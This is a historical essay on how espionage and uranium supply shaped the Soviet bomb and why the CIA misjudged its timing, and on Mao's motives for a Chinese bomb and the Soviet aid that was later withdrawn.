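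The American government also published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the physicist Henry Smyth, in August 1945. The book explained in general terms how the Manhattan Project had organized its work and which methods had succeeded. The Soviet government had it translated. The translators noticed that a later edition left out a sentence about an effect that could "poison" a reactor's output, and the deletion drew their attention to the effect.

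Spies supplied what the Smyth Report left out. At first their reports came mainly from Britain, whose program had partly merged with the American one. According to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet intelligence failed for a couple of years to recruit any of the people Moscow had targeted in the United States. Later it had several good sources. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the British delegation and worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from August 1944 to June 1946. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also passed on information from Los Alamos. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, reported on atomic policy. In 1947 and 1948 he was the British secretary of the committee that coordinated that policy among the United States, Britain and Canada.

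Kurchatov began reading these reports in early 1943. That March he wrote that they were of "enormous, inestimable importance" and would let Soviet researchers skip some of the most laborious stages. Reading them also made him interested in plutonium, which offered a way to avoid the difficult work of separating uranium isotopes. He asked the intelligence services to find out what seven American laboratories and universities were doing. By September 1944 he was working through another 3,000 pages.

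He could not tell most of his colleagues any of this. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and seminars without saying where they came from, and the physicists did the work independently. This took longer than copying, but it protected the program against false information and trained people who later had to solve problems that no spy had reported on. Some of the scientists who built the first bomb were shocked to learn in the 1990s that it was a copy.

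The extent of the German contribution is disputed. Cochran and colleagues call it "extremely limited," because Germany had made little progress toward a bomb, and Khariton said that no German took part in designing the weapon. Steury suggests that German expertise gave the Soviet program a quick start, but he supports this with the false claim that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. German scientists never completed a working reactor. Riehl's uranium metal, which the program badly needed in 1946, is better evidence of a German contribution. The Soviet government made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labor in 1949, an honor it gave to only a few dozen people in the project.

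### How much time the spies saved

Espionage saved the Soviet Union "a year or two," according to Burr, who relies on Holloway. The writer Richard Rhodes has put the gain at two years. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov thinks espionage saved time mainly by giving designers the critical mass, the smallest amount of plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. They needed this figure, and finding it by experiment was slow and dangerous. At least two American scientists died in such experiments.

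Other writers object that uranium and construction determined the date of the first test. The timetable supports them on bomb design. Khariton's bureau was ready to assemble a bomb within weeks of receiving enough plutonium, so better drawings could not have produced an earlier test. The American plans saved no time if the bureau could have finished its own design by mid-1949 without them, and about two years if it would have needed until 1951, when it tested its first original designs. The 1951 date is a rough upper limit, since the bureau spent part of the time between those dates copying the American bomb.

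Spies could also have saved time earlier, by influencing which plants the government built. Every year spent on an unpromising reactor or enrichment method would have delayed the plutonium itself. Kurchatov's 1943 request for more information about plutonium suggests that the spies' reports influenced this choice, although Soviet physicists had worked on chain reactions since 1940 and might have chosen the same route anyway. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that spies saved one or two years, but no one can test this closely. Without them, the Soviet Union would probably still have had a bomb by the early 1950s.

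In the contest model, these savings reduce the fear needed to explain why a poorer state keeps going. Without them, fear could offset a threefold cost handicap, about the size of the Soviet output gap, only if losing was twice as bad as winning was good. If, as an illustration, following cost half as much as leading, the handicap would fall to 1.5, and losing would have to be only half as bad as winning was good.

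Not every poor state could have used these advantages, because the plans for a plutonium bomb would have been of little use to a state that could not produce plutonium. Soviet physicists had a working cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, in Leningrad in the 1930s, and in 1940 Khariton and a colleague worked out the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. The Soviet Union also had a large metals industry, a police force that could conscript labor, and control of half of Europe.

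### What American intelligence expected

The CIA and its predecessor repeatedly estimated when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. They began with a fairly wide range and then settled on a date nearly four years too late.

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but probably not before 1953 |
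| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

In October 1946 the analysts warned their readers that long-range forecasts of this kind were "at best educated guesswork." They had few facts because the Soviet Union had stopped publishing in the field and its plants were deep inside the country. The last estimate in the table came out five days before the Soviet test.

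The analysts used the Manhattan Project as their timetable. In June 1947 they believed the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the American one of December 1942. They assumed that in the worst case it would now progress as fast as the United States had, and so would have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. Steury argues that the American experience was a poor guide because it ignored the advantages of going second. But the Soviet program took almost exactly as long as the American one to get from a first reactor to a bomb. If the analysts had known that the first Soviet reactor, F-1, started on 25 December 1946, they would have arrived at August 1949 by the same method.

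Part of their mistake was therefore the starting date. The larger mistake was to treat the American pace as the worst case and add more than three years to reach a "most probable" date. They added those years mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

Analysts based their uranium figures on prewar geological surveys. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They had no direct evidence of the deposits that Soviet miners were already working in the Ural Mountains.

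The Americans did have evidence from East Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, north of Leipzig, told American officers in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report and added that Soviet officials wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to a very high purity. Riehl needed this calcium to make uranium metal.

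Lowenhaupt reports that American industry made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses. Steury gives the same figure as total American output, which must be a slip, because Lowenhaupt also says that the leading American producer sold most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission. Either way, the Soviet order was for 360 tons a year, at least seventy times as much as American civilian industry used. British and American officials looked for ordinary uses in Europe that might explain the order and found none nearly large enough.

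The evidence kept improving. A source inside the plant supplied a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. An American laboratory tested samples and found them pure enough for reactor fuel. By 1948 a British agent was sending monthly figures for each box shipped, and Western officers took the operation seriously enough to plan its sabotage.

The calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947 American analysts inferred that the Soviet Union was apparently building two large plutonium reactors. In the same report they dismissed this conclusion because "a project of this size cannot be supported" by their estimate of Soviet ore. Lowenhaupt, who worked on these estimates, later called the reasoning "hubris." Nobody had considered that the Soviet planners might know how much uranium they had and that the American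 estimate might be too low.

The two estimates still conflicted in mid-1949. The calcium delivered by then could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. According to later figures, mines in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had by then produced about 1,700 tons of uranium. Not all of it had become metal, but the calcium was clearly the better guide. Even accurate surveys of Soviet territory would have missed most of the supply, because less than a quarter of the uranium in 1949 came from inside the Soviet Union.

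A change in the purity requirements at Bitterfeld was a clue to when the first reactor started. In November 1946 Soviet officials gave the plant requirements based on theory alone. In February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones, because F-1 had started and they could now measure what a reactor would tolerate. American analysts noticed the change but mistakenly attributed it to experiments with a partial model of a reactor, which was a more understandable error than the one about ore.

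### Why the analysts held on to the wrong number

In July 1948, the CIA's director told Truman in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that the agency's earlier figures for Soviet uranium ore had been too low. The agency therefore raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile in 1955, to at most 20 bombs if the Soviets built their first in 1953 and at most 50 if they built it in 1950. But it kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb.

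The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, and Steury suggests that they trusted geological data more than reports from informants. They also assumed that the shortage of rich ore canceled out whatever the Soviet Union had gained from German scientists or spying. The CIA did not believe that espionage had helped the Soviet program at all, and it held that view until at least July 1950, months after Fuchs confessed.

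The agency's Office of Reports and Estimates was also preoccupied with Berlin, Italy and whether Stalin meant to start a war. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts did well on the question of war, consistently judging a Soviet attack on the West to be unlikely.

American intelligence had been right about Germany, concluding during the war that it was far behind, as War on the Rocks points out in a review of Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies*. The British also misjudged the Soviet program, again mainly because of uranium. In July 1948 they forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, which was about sixteen months too late but much closer than the CIA's forecast.

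A month after the test, Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained to the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, of an "almost total failure." He blamed the reliance on prewar geology. In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, which his agency had called only remotely possible. The committee's chairman then read out the estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

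## Why Mao wanted the bomb

On 15 January 1955, Mao Zedong and other leaders of the Chinese Communist Party approved a secret plan to build an atomic bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) gives the usual explanation, that confrontations with the United States, above all the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, made them want one. But American leaders made their most explicit nuclear threats of that crisis in March 1955, two months after the decision, so those threats cannot have caused it.

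The table lists the main American threats and preparations up to that spring. Most of the entries come from *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), the journal version of a study by Gregory Kulacki, who used Chinese and Soviet documents as well as American ones.

| Date | What American leaders did or said | Public or secret | Did Beijing learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | President Truman sent the non-nuclear parts of ten atomic bombs to Guam | Not announced | Unclear |
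| November 1950 | Truman told reporters that using the bomb in Korea was under consideration | Public | Yes |
| May 1953 | President Dwight Eisenhower's government decided in principle to consider nuclear weapons if the Korean armistice talks failed | Secret | No credible evidence that it did |
| May 1953 | John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told India's prime minister that the war might widen | Private | Possibly, but Dulles did not mention nuclear weapons |
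| January 1954 | Dulles said the United States would rely on "massive retaliatory power" | Public | Almost certainly |
| Around December 1954 | The United States moved nuclear weapons to Okinawa | Secret | Unclear |
| March 1955 | Dulles, Eisenhower and Vice President Richard Nixon spoke of using tactical nuclear weapons | Public | Yes |
| Spring 1955 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff chose targets along the Chinese coast | Secret | Unclear |

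### From the paper tiger to Korea

In August 1946, during the civil war against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, Mao told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atomic bomb was "a paper tiger." But in the same interview he also called it "a weapon of mass slaughter" (Kulacki 2020, *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait*). Mao believed that people decided wars, and he did not want his followers to lose heart because the Americans, who were helping Chiang, had the bomb.

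Mao may already have wanted a bomb himself. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), the head of the party's secret service began recruiting Chinese scientists abroad after the interview, especially specialists in rockets and nuclear energy. The recruiting is weak evidence of a plan to build a bomb, since the party did not yet govern China and had many uses for scientists.

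When Mao visited Moscow in early 1950, Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet test. Shen and Xia think the visit made Mao more determined to have his own bomb, but they cite no document from the time that shows this.

The Korean War made the American bomb an immediate problem for China. In the autumn of 1950 Lin Biao opposed sending troops, partly because the United States might drop atomic bombs on Chinese cities. Soldiers massing at the border also feared the bomb. Their officers told them that it would not decide a battle, that it would kill American troops as well, and that the world would condemn its use. Mao went to war anyway, but gave the final order only after Stalin promised that Soviet aircraft would defend Chinese territory.

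Truman's remark to reporters came soon afterward. In December the Chinese foreign ministry promised to "smash the myth" in a document that listed the bomb's limited physical effects. In private, the army took the bomb more seriously. In 1952 it sent nuclear specialists to Korea to prepare the troops for a possible attack, and in 1953 it built what it called anti-atom shelters deep inside mountains near the front.

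Kulacki writes that the threats of these years led Chinese leaders to look more seriously into building nuclear weapons. Because no attack followed, the threats also seemed to confirm Mao's view that the Americans used the bomb mainly to frighten people.

### What Dulles told Nehru

In January 1956 *Life* magazine published Dulles's account of how the Korean War had ended. He said he had given Beijing an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use nuclear weapons if the talks did not progress, and he thought it fair to infer that the warning had worked. Dingman (1988) points out in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* that Dulles was answering partisan critics at the start of an election year.

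Dulles's own record from the time describes something much vaguer. He supposedly sent the warning through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, whom he met in New Delhi in May 1953. In *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, Dulles (1953) says he told Nehru that if the talks broke down, the Americans would probably make "a stronger rather than a lesser military exertion", and the fighting might spread. He added in a note that he assumed Nehru would pass this on.

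Dulles also recorded that Nehru brought the remark up again the next day and said it was hard to know where more intense fighting might end. Dulles let the subject drop. Nehru later denied conveying a nuclear threat. Washington also had its ambassador in Moscow explain the armistice proposals to Molotov, but told him to avoid any suggestion of a threat.

There is no credible evidence that anyone told China about the nuclear deliberations of May 1953. China had other reasons to settle the Korean War. Its leaders had decided two years earlier to negotiate while they fought. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors wanted to end the war and withdrew their pilots in May.

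Still, Chinese leaders thought Eisenhower was threatening them. Near the end of the war, Premier Zhou Enlai said that the new president had "fired empty cannons to scare people" and had talked of nuclear intimidation. In September 1953, two months after the armistice, Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese troops in Korea, told the government council to pay more attention to a weapon the Americans were using to bluff and threaten. In his speech of January 1954, Dulles said that the fighting had stopped because Mao faced the possibility that it would spread beyond the limits and methods he had chosen. Even if the warning of 1953 never reached Beijing, Dulles had publicly boasted, a year before Mao approved the bomb program, that such pressure worked.

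### The request to Khrushchev

After losing the civil war, Chiang's government had moved to Taiwan. It also held several small islands just off the mainland coast and used them to raid Chinese shipping. In the summer of 1954 Mao feared that a defense treaty between Chiang and the United States would make Taiwan's separation permanent. On 3 September Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, one of the islands. The United States signed the treaty in December.

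In October 1954, between the first shelling and the treaty, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, visited Beijing. Mao told him that China was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. The request surprised Khrushchev, who said that China should spend its money on its economy, since the Soviet Union already protected it. But he was competing for power in Moscow and wanted Mao's support, so he offered to help with a small research reactor.

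Mao sounded less ambitious a few days later. According to *Minutes of Talks with Mao Tse-tung, Beijing, 23 October 1954* (1954), an Indian record, he told Nehru that China had just begun scientific research but had no money for a bomb, and that "we cannot possibly undertake it now." He also said the two sides in the Cold War were equal in arms because the Soviet Union had the bomb too. Mao had good reason to hide his plans from a foreign leader, but China really was poor. If he meant what he said, he wanted a bomb in October 1954 but did not think China could start on one.

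### The meeting of January 1955

A program looked more practical because prospectors had found promising uranium deposits in Liaoning in the northeast and Guangxi in the south, and the Soviet Union was preparing to offer more help with atomic energy.

The geologist Li Siguang and the physicist Qian Sanqiang were among those who briefed the party leaders on 15 January. In the remarks that Shen and Xia quote, Mao says the leadership has been too busy with other matters to deal with this one, but must do so sooner or later. He continues, "Now, [because] the Soviet Union is giving us assistance, we must achieve success!" He says China could also succeed by itself if it has the people and resources, and he does not mention the United States or Taiwan in these remarks.

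On 17 January, Moscow publicly offered China and several Eastern European countries reactors and fissionable materials for peaceful use. It seems more likely that this coming offer prompted the meeting, although Shen and Xia suggest that the meeting prompted the offer. Mao already spoke of Soviet help as a fact on the 15th, and two weeks later Zhou told the State Council, China's cabinet, that the leadership had discussed the matter internally many times before the announcement.

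Zhou's speech of 31 January also shows how the leaders connected the bomb with American pressure. He said the United States was "trying to use terror to scare us," and was using the threat of war over Taiwan in the same way. He criticized people who dismissed the atomic bomb as nothing special. He said atomic weapons were not very hard to master if China had Soviet help and worked seriously. He also called for a national petition against atomic weapons.

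The uranium and the Soviet offer explain the timing better than any American threat does. They cannot explain why Mao wanted a bomb, because many countries had uranium and foreign reactors but did not want one, and Mao had asked Khrushchev for help before the larger offer. American pressure better explains his motive, though the Taiwan crisis can have been only part of it, because the Korean War and the Dulles speech came earlier.

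### The threats of March 1955

On 18 January, three days after the secret meeting, Chinese troops captured Yijiangshan, a small Nationalist-held island. China took the nearby Dachen islands in February after Chiang's forces withdrew under American protection. Dulles concluded that China was preparing to invade Taiwan itself. Early in March he told Eisenhower that the United States might have to use atomic missiles, and Eisenhower agreed.

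Dulles then said in a radio address that American forces in the region had "new and powerful weapons of precision" that could destroy military targets without endangering civilians nearby. On 17 March Nixon said that tactical atomic explosives were now conventional and that the United States would use them against any aggressor in the Pacific. That week Eisenhower compared such weapons to bullets. The aircraft carrier *Midway* was patrolling off southern China with nuclear bombs aboard, and the Chinese press reported that the American fleet had them.

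In private, officials were less sure that these strikes would spare civilians. The Joint Chiefs had picked roads, railways and airfields from Ningbo to Guangzhou as targets. Dulles warned in an April memo that attacks on this scale risked large civilian casualties and that some winds might carry fallout to Taiwan.

That April, Zhou complained that Washington was openly boasting of nuclear missiles as conventional weapons. China's leaders therefore knew of the threats, which may well have strengthened their commitment to the program they had just approved. Peng, by then defense minister, had submitted a formal plan for it in February.

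### Why the Soviet umbrella did not satisfy Mao

China already had a nuclear umbrella: the Soviet Union, a nuclear-armed ally, had promised to defend it. The alliance treaty of 1950 committed each side to help the other against an invader "with all means at its disposal." Shen and Xia say the Soviet foreign ministry chose the phrase to allude to Stalin's offer of nuclear protection. In 1954, Khrushchev cited this protection as an argument against a Chinese bomb. If the Soviet promise had removed the disadvantage of having no bomb, Mao would have had much less to gain from building one.

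But the promise was meant for an attack on China. It did not cover an attempt by Mao to take Taiwan, and China's claim to the island was the most likely cause of war. Stalin had refused to support an assault on Taiwan in 1949. *China versus the United States* quotes the historian Xiaobing Li, who writes that during the crisis of 1954–55 Moscow said it was unwilling to use atomic weapons if the Americans retaliated for an invasion of the island. This was sensible from Khrushchev's point of view, since he would have been risking Soviet cities for an island that mattered little to him.

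The Korean War had also shown Mao that Moscow decided when help arrived. Stalin urged China to fight, then backed away from his offer of air support over Korea while Chinese leaders were still debating whether to enter the war. Soviet pilots began flying over the border in November 1950, but they withdrew in 1953, before the armistice was signed, which left China more exposed to nuclear attack.

Later events gave Mao more reason to distrust the Soviet Union. In January 1958 he reportedly called the Soviet umbrella "unreliable." When the Soviet Union proposed a joint submarine force later that year, he accused its ambassador of extending "Russian nationalism to China's coast." In October 1959 Khrushchev told him privately that the Soviet Union would not fight over Taiwan but would keep saying publicly that it would. These exchanges show that Mao's distrust was justified, but they came too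 late to prove that it motivated him in January 1955.

China and the Soviet Union were close at that time. Mao had praised the alliance in a telegram to Khrushchev during the crisis, and he had told Nehru that Soviet bombs balanced American ones. Kulacki concludes from Chinese and Soviet records that Eisenhower was wrong to think he could attack China with little risk of Soviet retaliation. Soviet protection may therefore have been more reliable than Mao feared.

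Mao asked for a bomb in 1955, just when Soviet protection seemed most secure, so fear of depending on that protection was probably one of his motives. The evidence for this motive is less direct than the evidence that he resented American threats. The two motives reinforced each other, since Mao needed a protector mainly because the United States could threaten him. For several years he relied on Soviet technical help to develop a bomb meant to end his need for Soviet protection.

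### Being bullied and being a great power

On 25 April 1956 Mao told the Politburo that China would have more aircraft and artillery, as well as the atomic bomb. "In today's world," he said, "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing." Writers often quote this sentence (Mao 1956, *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting*) as his reason for the program. In the Chinese original, Mao refers only to being bullied by "others" and names no country.

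Mao was arguing about the budget. Military spending, in which his term also included administration, had taken thirty percent of the state budget under the first five-year plan. He wanted to cut it to about twenty percent and put the money into factories. He said anyone who truly wanted a bomb would accept the cut, because only a faster-growing economy could produce one.

The line about bullying was therefore meant to persuade generals to give up money. Mao probably also believed it, because he had made the same argument before the decision and in a different setting. In 1954 he said that imperialists bullied China because it had so little, and he imagined them asking, "how many atomic bombs do you have?"

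Mao's proposal to shift part of the army's share of the budget to factories that would take years to build also suggests that he did not expect an attack soon. Some of his commanders were more worried, and after the Korean War they had agreed to prepare for a general nuclear war that might break out at any time. But Mao, like Stalin in 1945, seems to have feared coercion more than imminent destruction.

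Among Mao's motives, fear is hard to separate from a desire for standing. Shen and Xia say that he had long craved nuclear power and was determined to join the nuclear club. Chen Yi, who became foreign minister in 1958, said he could not be very firm at the negotiating table without the bomb. He could have meant that he feared blackmail or that he wanted China to count for more. Chinese leaders also remembered a century in which foreign powers had taken control of large parts of the country, and they saw weakness and humiliation as much the same thing.

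Mao's early interest also leaves open whether he wanted the bomb for prestige alone. His request to Khrushchev shows that he wanted a bomb before January 1955, but by then he had already fought the United States in Korea and begun the confrontation over Taiwan. To show that prestige was his only motive, historians would need evidence of a serious plan from a time when he did not regard the United States as an enemy. The earliest sign of interest is the recruitment of 1946, when the Americans were already arming his opponents.

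### Did the threats deter China?

Kulacki argues that the American threats over Taiwan were neither necessary nor effective. Chinese leaders had no plan to invade Taiwan in these years, because their navy and air force were too weak. On 5 March 1955, days before Dulles's radio address, Mao wrote to Khrushchev that even preparations to take Jinmen and Mazu, another island group, would need three or four years. He was content to keep up the tension, since it divided the United States from its allies. He also planned to seek talks through the Asian and African states about to meet at Bandung, Indonesia.

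Zhou offered talks at Bandung in late April, as Mao had planned. Mao's letter is strong evidence that nuclear threats did not force the offer, because he had described the plan before the threats began. American officials could easily believe that the threats had worked, though, and *China versus the United States* calls the timing suggestive.

The Korean War also supports Kulacki's broader argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence* calls the war convincing evidence that fear of American nuclear weapons did not keep China from attacking American troops.

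Yet Chinese leaders behaved as though American power did restrain them. They forbade their pilots to engage American aircraft unless attacked. In December 1954 Mao delayed an assault on one of the islands because the US Navy was holding maneuvers nearby. The historian Shu Guang Zhang, also quoted in *China versus the United States*, believes that China would have tried to take Jinmen and Mazu if its leaders had not worried about the nuclear threat. Even in the letter Kulacki relies on, Mao said that China would not move against Taiwan as long as American forces were there.

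These views are compatible if American forces deterred China and the speeches added little. Mao could see the fleet, knew that the United States had thousands of bombs, and could work out without Nixon's speeches that it might use them. It is uncertain how much of his caution came from the bombs and how much from the fleet, which China could not have beaten even in a conventional war.

If Kulacki is right about the speeches, they gained Washington nothing in the Taiwan Strait and gave Chinese leaders further reason to finish a bomb that would make such threats riskier to repeat. In the contest model, a threat of this kind raises the follower's loser penalty, so the leader gains nothing and faces a more determined rival.

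Successful threats could also have made Mao want the bomb. In October 1958, after a second crisis over the islands, he reportedly said that China had only "hand grenades," which were good enough against Chiang's troops but not against Americans with nuclear weapons. He added that once everybody had nuclear weapons, very likely nobody would use them. If the memoir that records this is accurate, American power did hold Mao back, and that was one of his reasons for wanting the bomb.

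More tactful American leaders might have removed some of that motive, but probably not most of it. Even if Dulles had said nothing, the United States would still have had its arsenal, its fleet and its treaty with Chiang, and Mao would still have depended on Moscow for protection.

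## How China built the bomb with and then without Soviet help

China's bomb program began as a Soviet aid project. Soviet geologists helped look for uranium, Soviet engineers designed the plants, and Soviet physicists trained many of the people who would run them. Khrushchev withdrew this help between June 1959 and August 1960, during one of the worst famines in China's history. Chinese leaders argued over whether to continue and decided to go on, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

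### What Moscow promised

The first agreements covered only peaceful uses of atomic energy, which let Khrushchev help Mao without arming him. According to the memoirs of Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing, the Chinese said repeatedly that they wanted to learn how to make material for a bomb, but Moscow declined to respond. The table draws mainly on Shen and Xia.

| Agreement | What the Soviet Union undertook to provide | What followed |
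|---|---|---|
| January 1955 | Geologists and equipment for uranium prospecting, with surplus ore to go to the Soviet Union | Joint surveys began, and China took over the management in 1956 |
| April 1955 | A research reactor, a cyclotron, fuel and training | Both machines were running near Beijing by 1958 |
| March 1956 | Half the cost of a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow | Leading Chinese physicists worked there, and China paid a fifth of the cost |
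| August 1956 | Help in building nuclear plants and laboratories | Design and construction began |
| October 1957 | A teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, enrichment equipment and missiles | Missiles and some equipment arrived, but the model and blueprints never did |
| September 1958 | Detailed terms for the plants, with completion in 1959 or 1960 | Nine of 30 promised projects were complete by September 1960 |

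The October 1957 agreement was the first to cover the bomb itself. Shen and Xia attribute it to Khrushchev's troubles at home. In June 1957 a group of senior colleagues tried to remove him. He defeated them, and on 5 July he sent a deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, to ask for Mao's backing, which Mao gave. Arkhipov had been unable to answer a Chinese request for help with bombs and missiles in June, but on 22 July he told Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons research, that Moscow was willing. The timing makes this explanation persuasive, although Shen and Xia cite no document in which Khrushchev offers nuclear help in return for Mao's backing.

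The training probably mattered as much as the machines. In May 1957 Yevgeny Vorobyov, a close aide of Kurchatov, arrived at the Institute of Physics in Beijing with about a dozen specialists. The institute's head at the time recalled that it had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyov came and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The second number must include technicians and other staff, but the growth was clearly very large. Estimates of how many Soviet specialists worked on the nuclear program range from 640, in Russian sources, to more than 1,000, in a former Chinese vice minister's recollection.

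In December 1957 two trains brought Soviet R-2 missiles to China, and Soviet soldiers came to teach the Chinese how to operate them. The R-2 was an improved version of the German V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired it. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained engineer who led China's missile research, told the trainees that the R-2 was a teaching tool that would help them avoid detours.

### What Moscow kept back

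Soviet specialists in China worked under orders that limited what they could say. Those who lectured on the atomic bomb could discuss only a design from 1951, and each could cover only his own part of it. Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share a newer design. In 1959 the commander of the Soviet missile forces told a general leaving for China to teach only about equipment that had already arrived. Some earlier advisers had never received clear instructions and, fearing punishment, told the Chinese little beyond what was in the newspapers.

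The most serious gap was in uranium enrichment. The Soviet Union had agreed to equip a gaseous diffusion plant in the northwestern city of Lanzhou. Such a plant separates isotopes by pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Soviet engineers were still installing machinery at Lanzhou in the summer of 1960, but Moscow never shared the barrier technology, according to the Chinese scholars Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, whom Shen and Xia quote.

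Nie concluded that the Soviet Union meant to keep "a substantial distance ahead of us" and to let China copy only outdated equipment. Khrushchev later claimed that he had kept no secrets from the Chinese, but the rules for the lecturers alone show that he exaggerated.

### Why Khrushchev changed course

As late as April 1958, Khrushchev assured Zhou Enlai that the bomb model would come quickly. That August, Mao resumed shelling Jinmen without consulting Moscow. The crisis caught Khrushchev off guard, and he had to promise publicly to protect China with nuclear weapons.

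A quarrel over an American missile made matters worse. During the crisis, a Taiwanese aircraft fired a Sidewinder that fell in China without exploding, and Soviet officers asked to examine it. The Chinese ignored the request, then refused it. When they handed the missile over months later, its guidance sensor was missing. Khrushchev consulted Yefim Slavsky, who by then ran the Soviet nuclear ministry, and decided to reconsider giving China the bomb model. Unless relations improved, he thought "the later the better" for China to master atomic technology.

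Soviet officials then stalled. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model, and when it was finished they objected that it was not secure enough. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send them.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership finally approved a letter to Beijing. It said that the Soviet Union was close to an agreement with the United States and Britain to ban nuclear tests, and that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned that China was receiving a bomb. The Soviet leaders proposed to decide later what to do, and pointed out that China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material. They also promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp if war broke out, but Mao wanted to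 escape that kind of dependence.

The test-ban talks were probably not the main reason. They opened in Geneva in October 1958, within weeks of the Jinmen crisis, so the timing fits both explanations. Khrushchev's exchange with Slavsky is better evidence, because it concerned relations with China and not the talks. Shen and Xia add that Khrushchev had beaten his rivals by 1958 and needed Mao's support less.

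Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, puts more weight on Mao's attitude to nuclear war. Mao was willing to contemplate the death of half of humanity if socialism won, and Zhao argues that Khrushchev ended the aid because this recklessness alarmed him. Mao did shock his hosts when he talked this way in Moscow in November 1957, but Soviet help continued through the first half of 1958, and Khrushchev's letter to Zhou came five months after the speech. The speech more likely began to worry Khrushchev seriously after Jinmen, when Mao seemed ready to take such risks.

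Khrushchev apparently meant the letter of June 1959 as a warning, since he approved sending six more military-technology experts that September. But after he and Mao had a bitter meeting in October, Soviet officials delayed or refused almost every Chinese request. In June 1960 Moscow recalled its specialists from the Institute of Atomic Energy. The engineers installing equipment at Lanzhou left on 8 July, and the last Soviet specialists in the nuclear industry had left by 23 August. They took important blueprints with them, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model a "blunder," because it came too late to stop the program and left Moscow without leverage.

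### Continuing through the famine

When the specialists left, 21 of the 30 projects were unfinished, and nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese teams pieced together documents that the specialists had shredded, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*.

The Chinese had begun to prepare for this a year earlier. In July 1959 Zhou told the heads of the nuclear ministry that China would start from the beginning and take eight years to develop a bomb. The first bomb was code-named 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. In July 1960 Nie wrote to Mao that the Soviet stranglehold on key technology was infuriating, but "indignation is useless." He wanted China to rely on its own researchers and to collect whatever it could from the West. Two weeks later Mao said that if Khrushchev had given China advanced technology,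 the debt would have been hard to repay.

China could no longer pursue two kinds of fissile material at the same pace. In April 1960, before the final recall of Soviet specialists, the program's leaders chose enriched uranium over plutonium. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* explains that they did so mainly because the plutonium complex at Jiuquan was behind schedule. After the specialists left, officials shut down the unfinished plutonium plant.

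By then people were starving. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialize within a few years, had taken peasants from the fields, and officials seized grain on the basis of invented harvest figures. Zhao puts the deaths at 30 million or more, and historians' estimates range from about 15 million to well over 40 million. Maddison's figures show Chinese output falling by about a fifth between 1959 and 1962. The weapons program's scientists went hungry too, and Nie had to ask the navy and the regional army commands to send them meat, fish and soybeans. The program had also lost recruits to Mao's earlier campaign against "rightists", in which the authorities exiled 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates to the countryside.

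In the summer of 1961 senior officials met at Beidaihe and debated whether to suspend work on the bomb. The heads of the arms industry wanted to put it off and make conventional weapons. Nie and the officials in charge of weapons research wanted to continue, and argued that abandoning such research halfway was the worst thing to do. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, sided with Nie.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Mao decided to go on even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. The joke began with Khrushchev, who had warned that a country building a bomb without adequate resources might lose its pants. Time's *Red China* reported that Chen Yi told visiting Japanese journalists in the autumn of 1963 that China would take that risk. He also admitted that economic trouble and the Soviet withdrawal had caused serious delays, and said that even a crude test was several years away. China tested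 a bomb a year later, so he was probably hiding the schedule.

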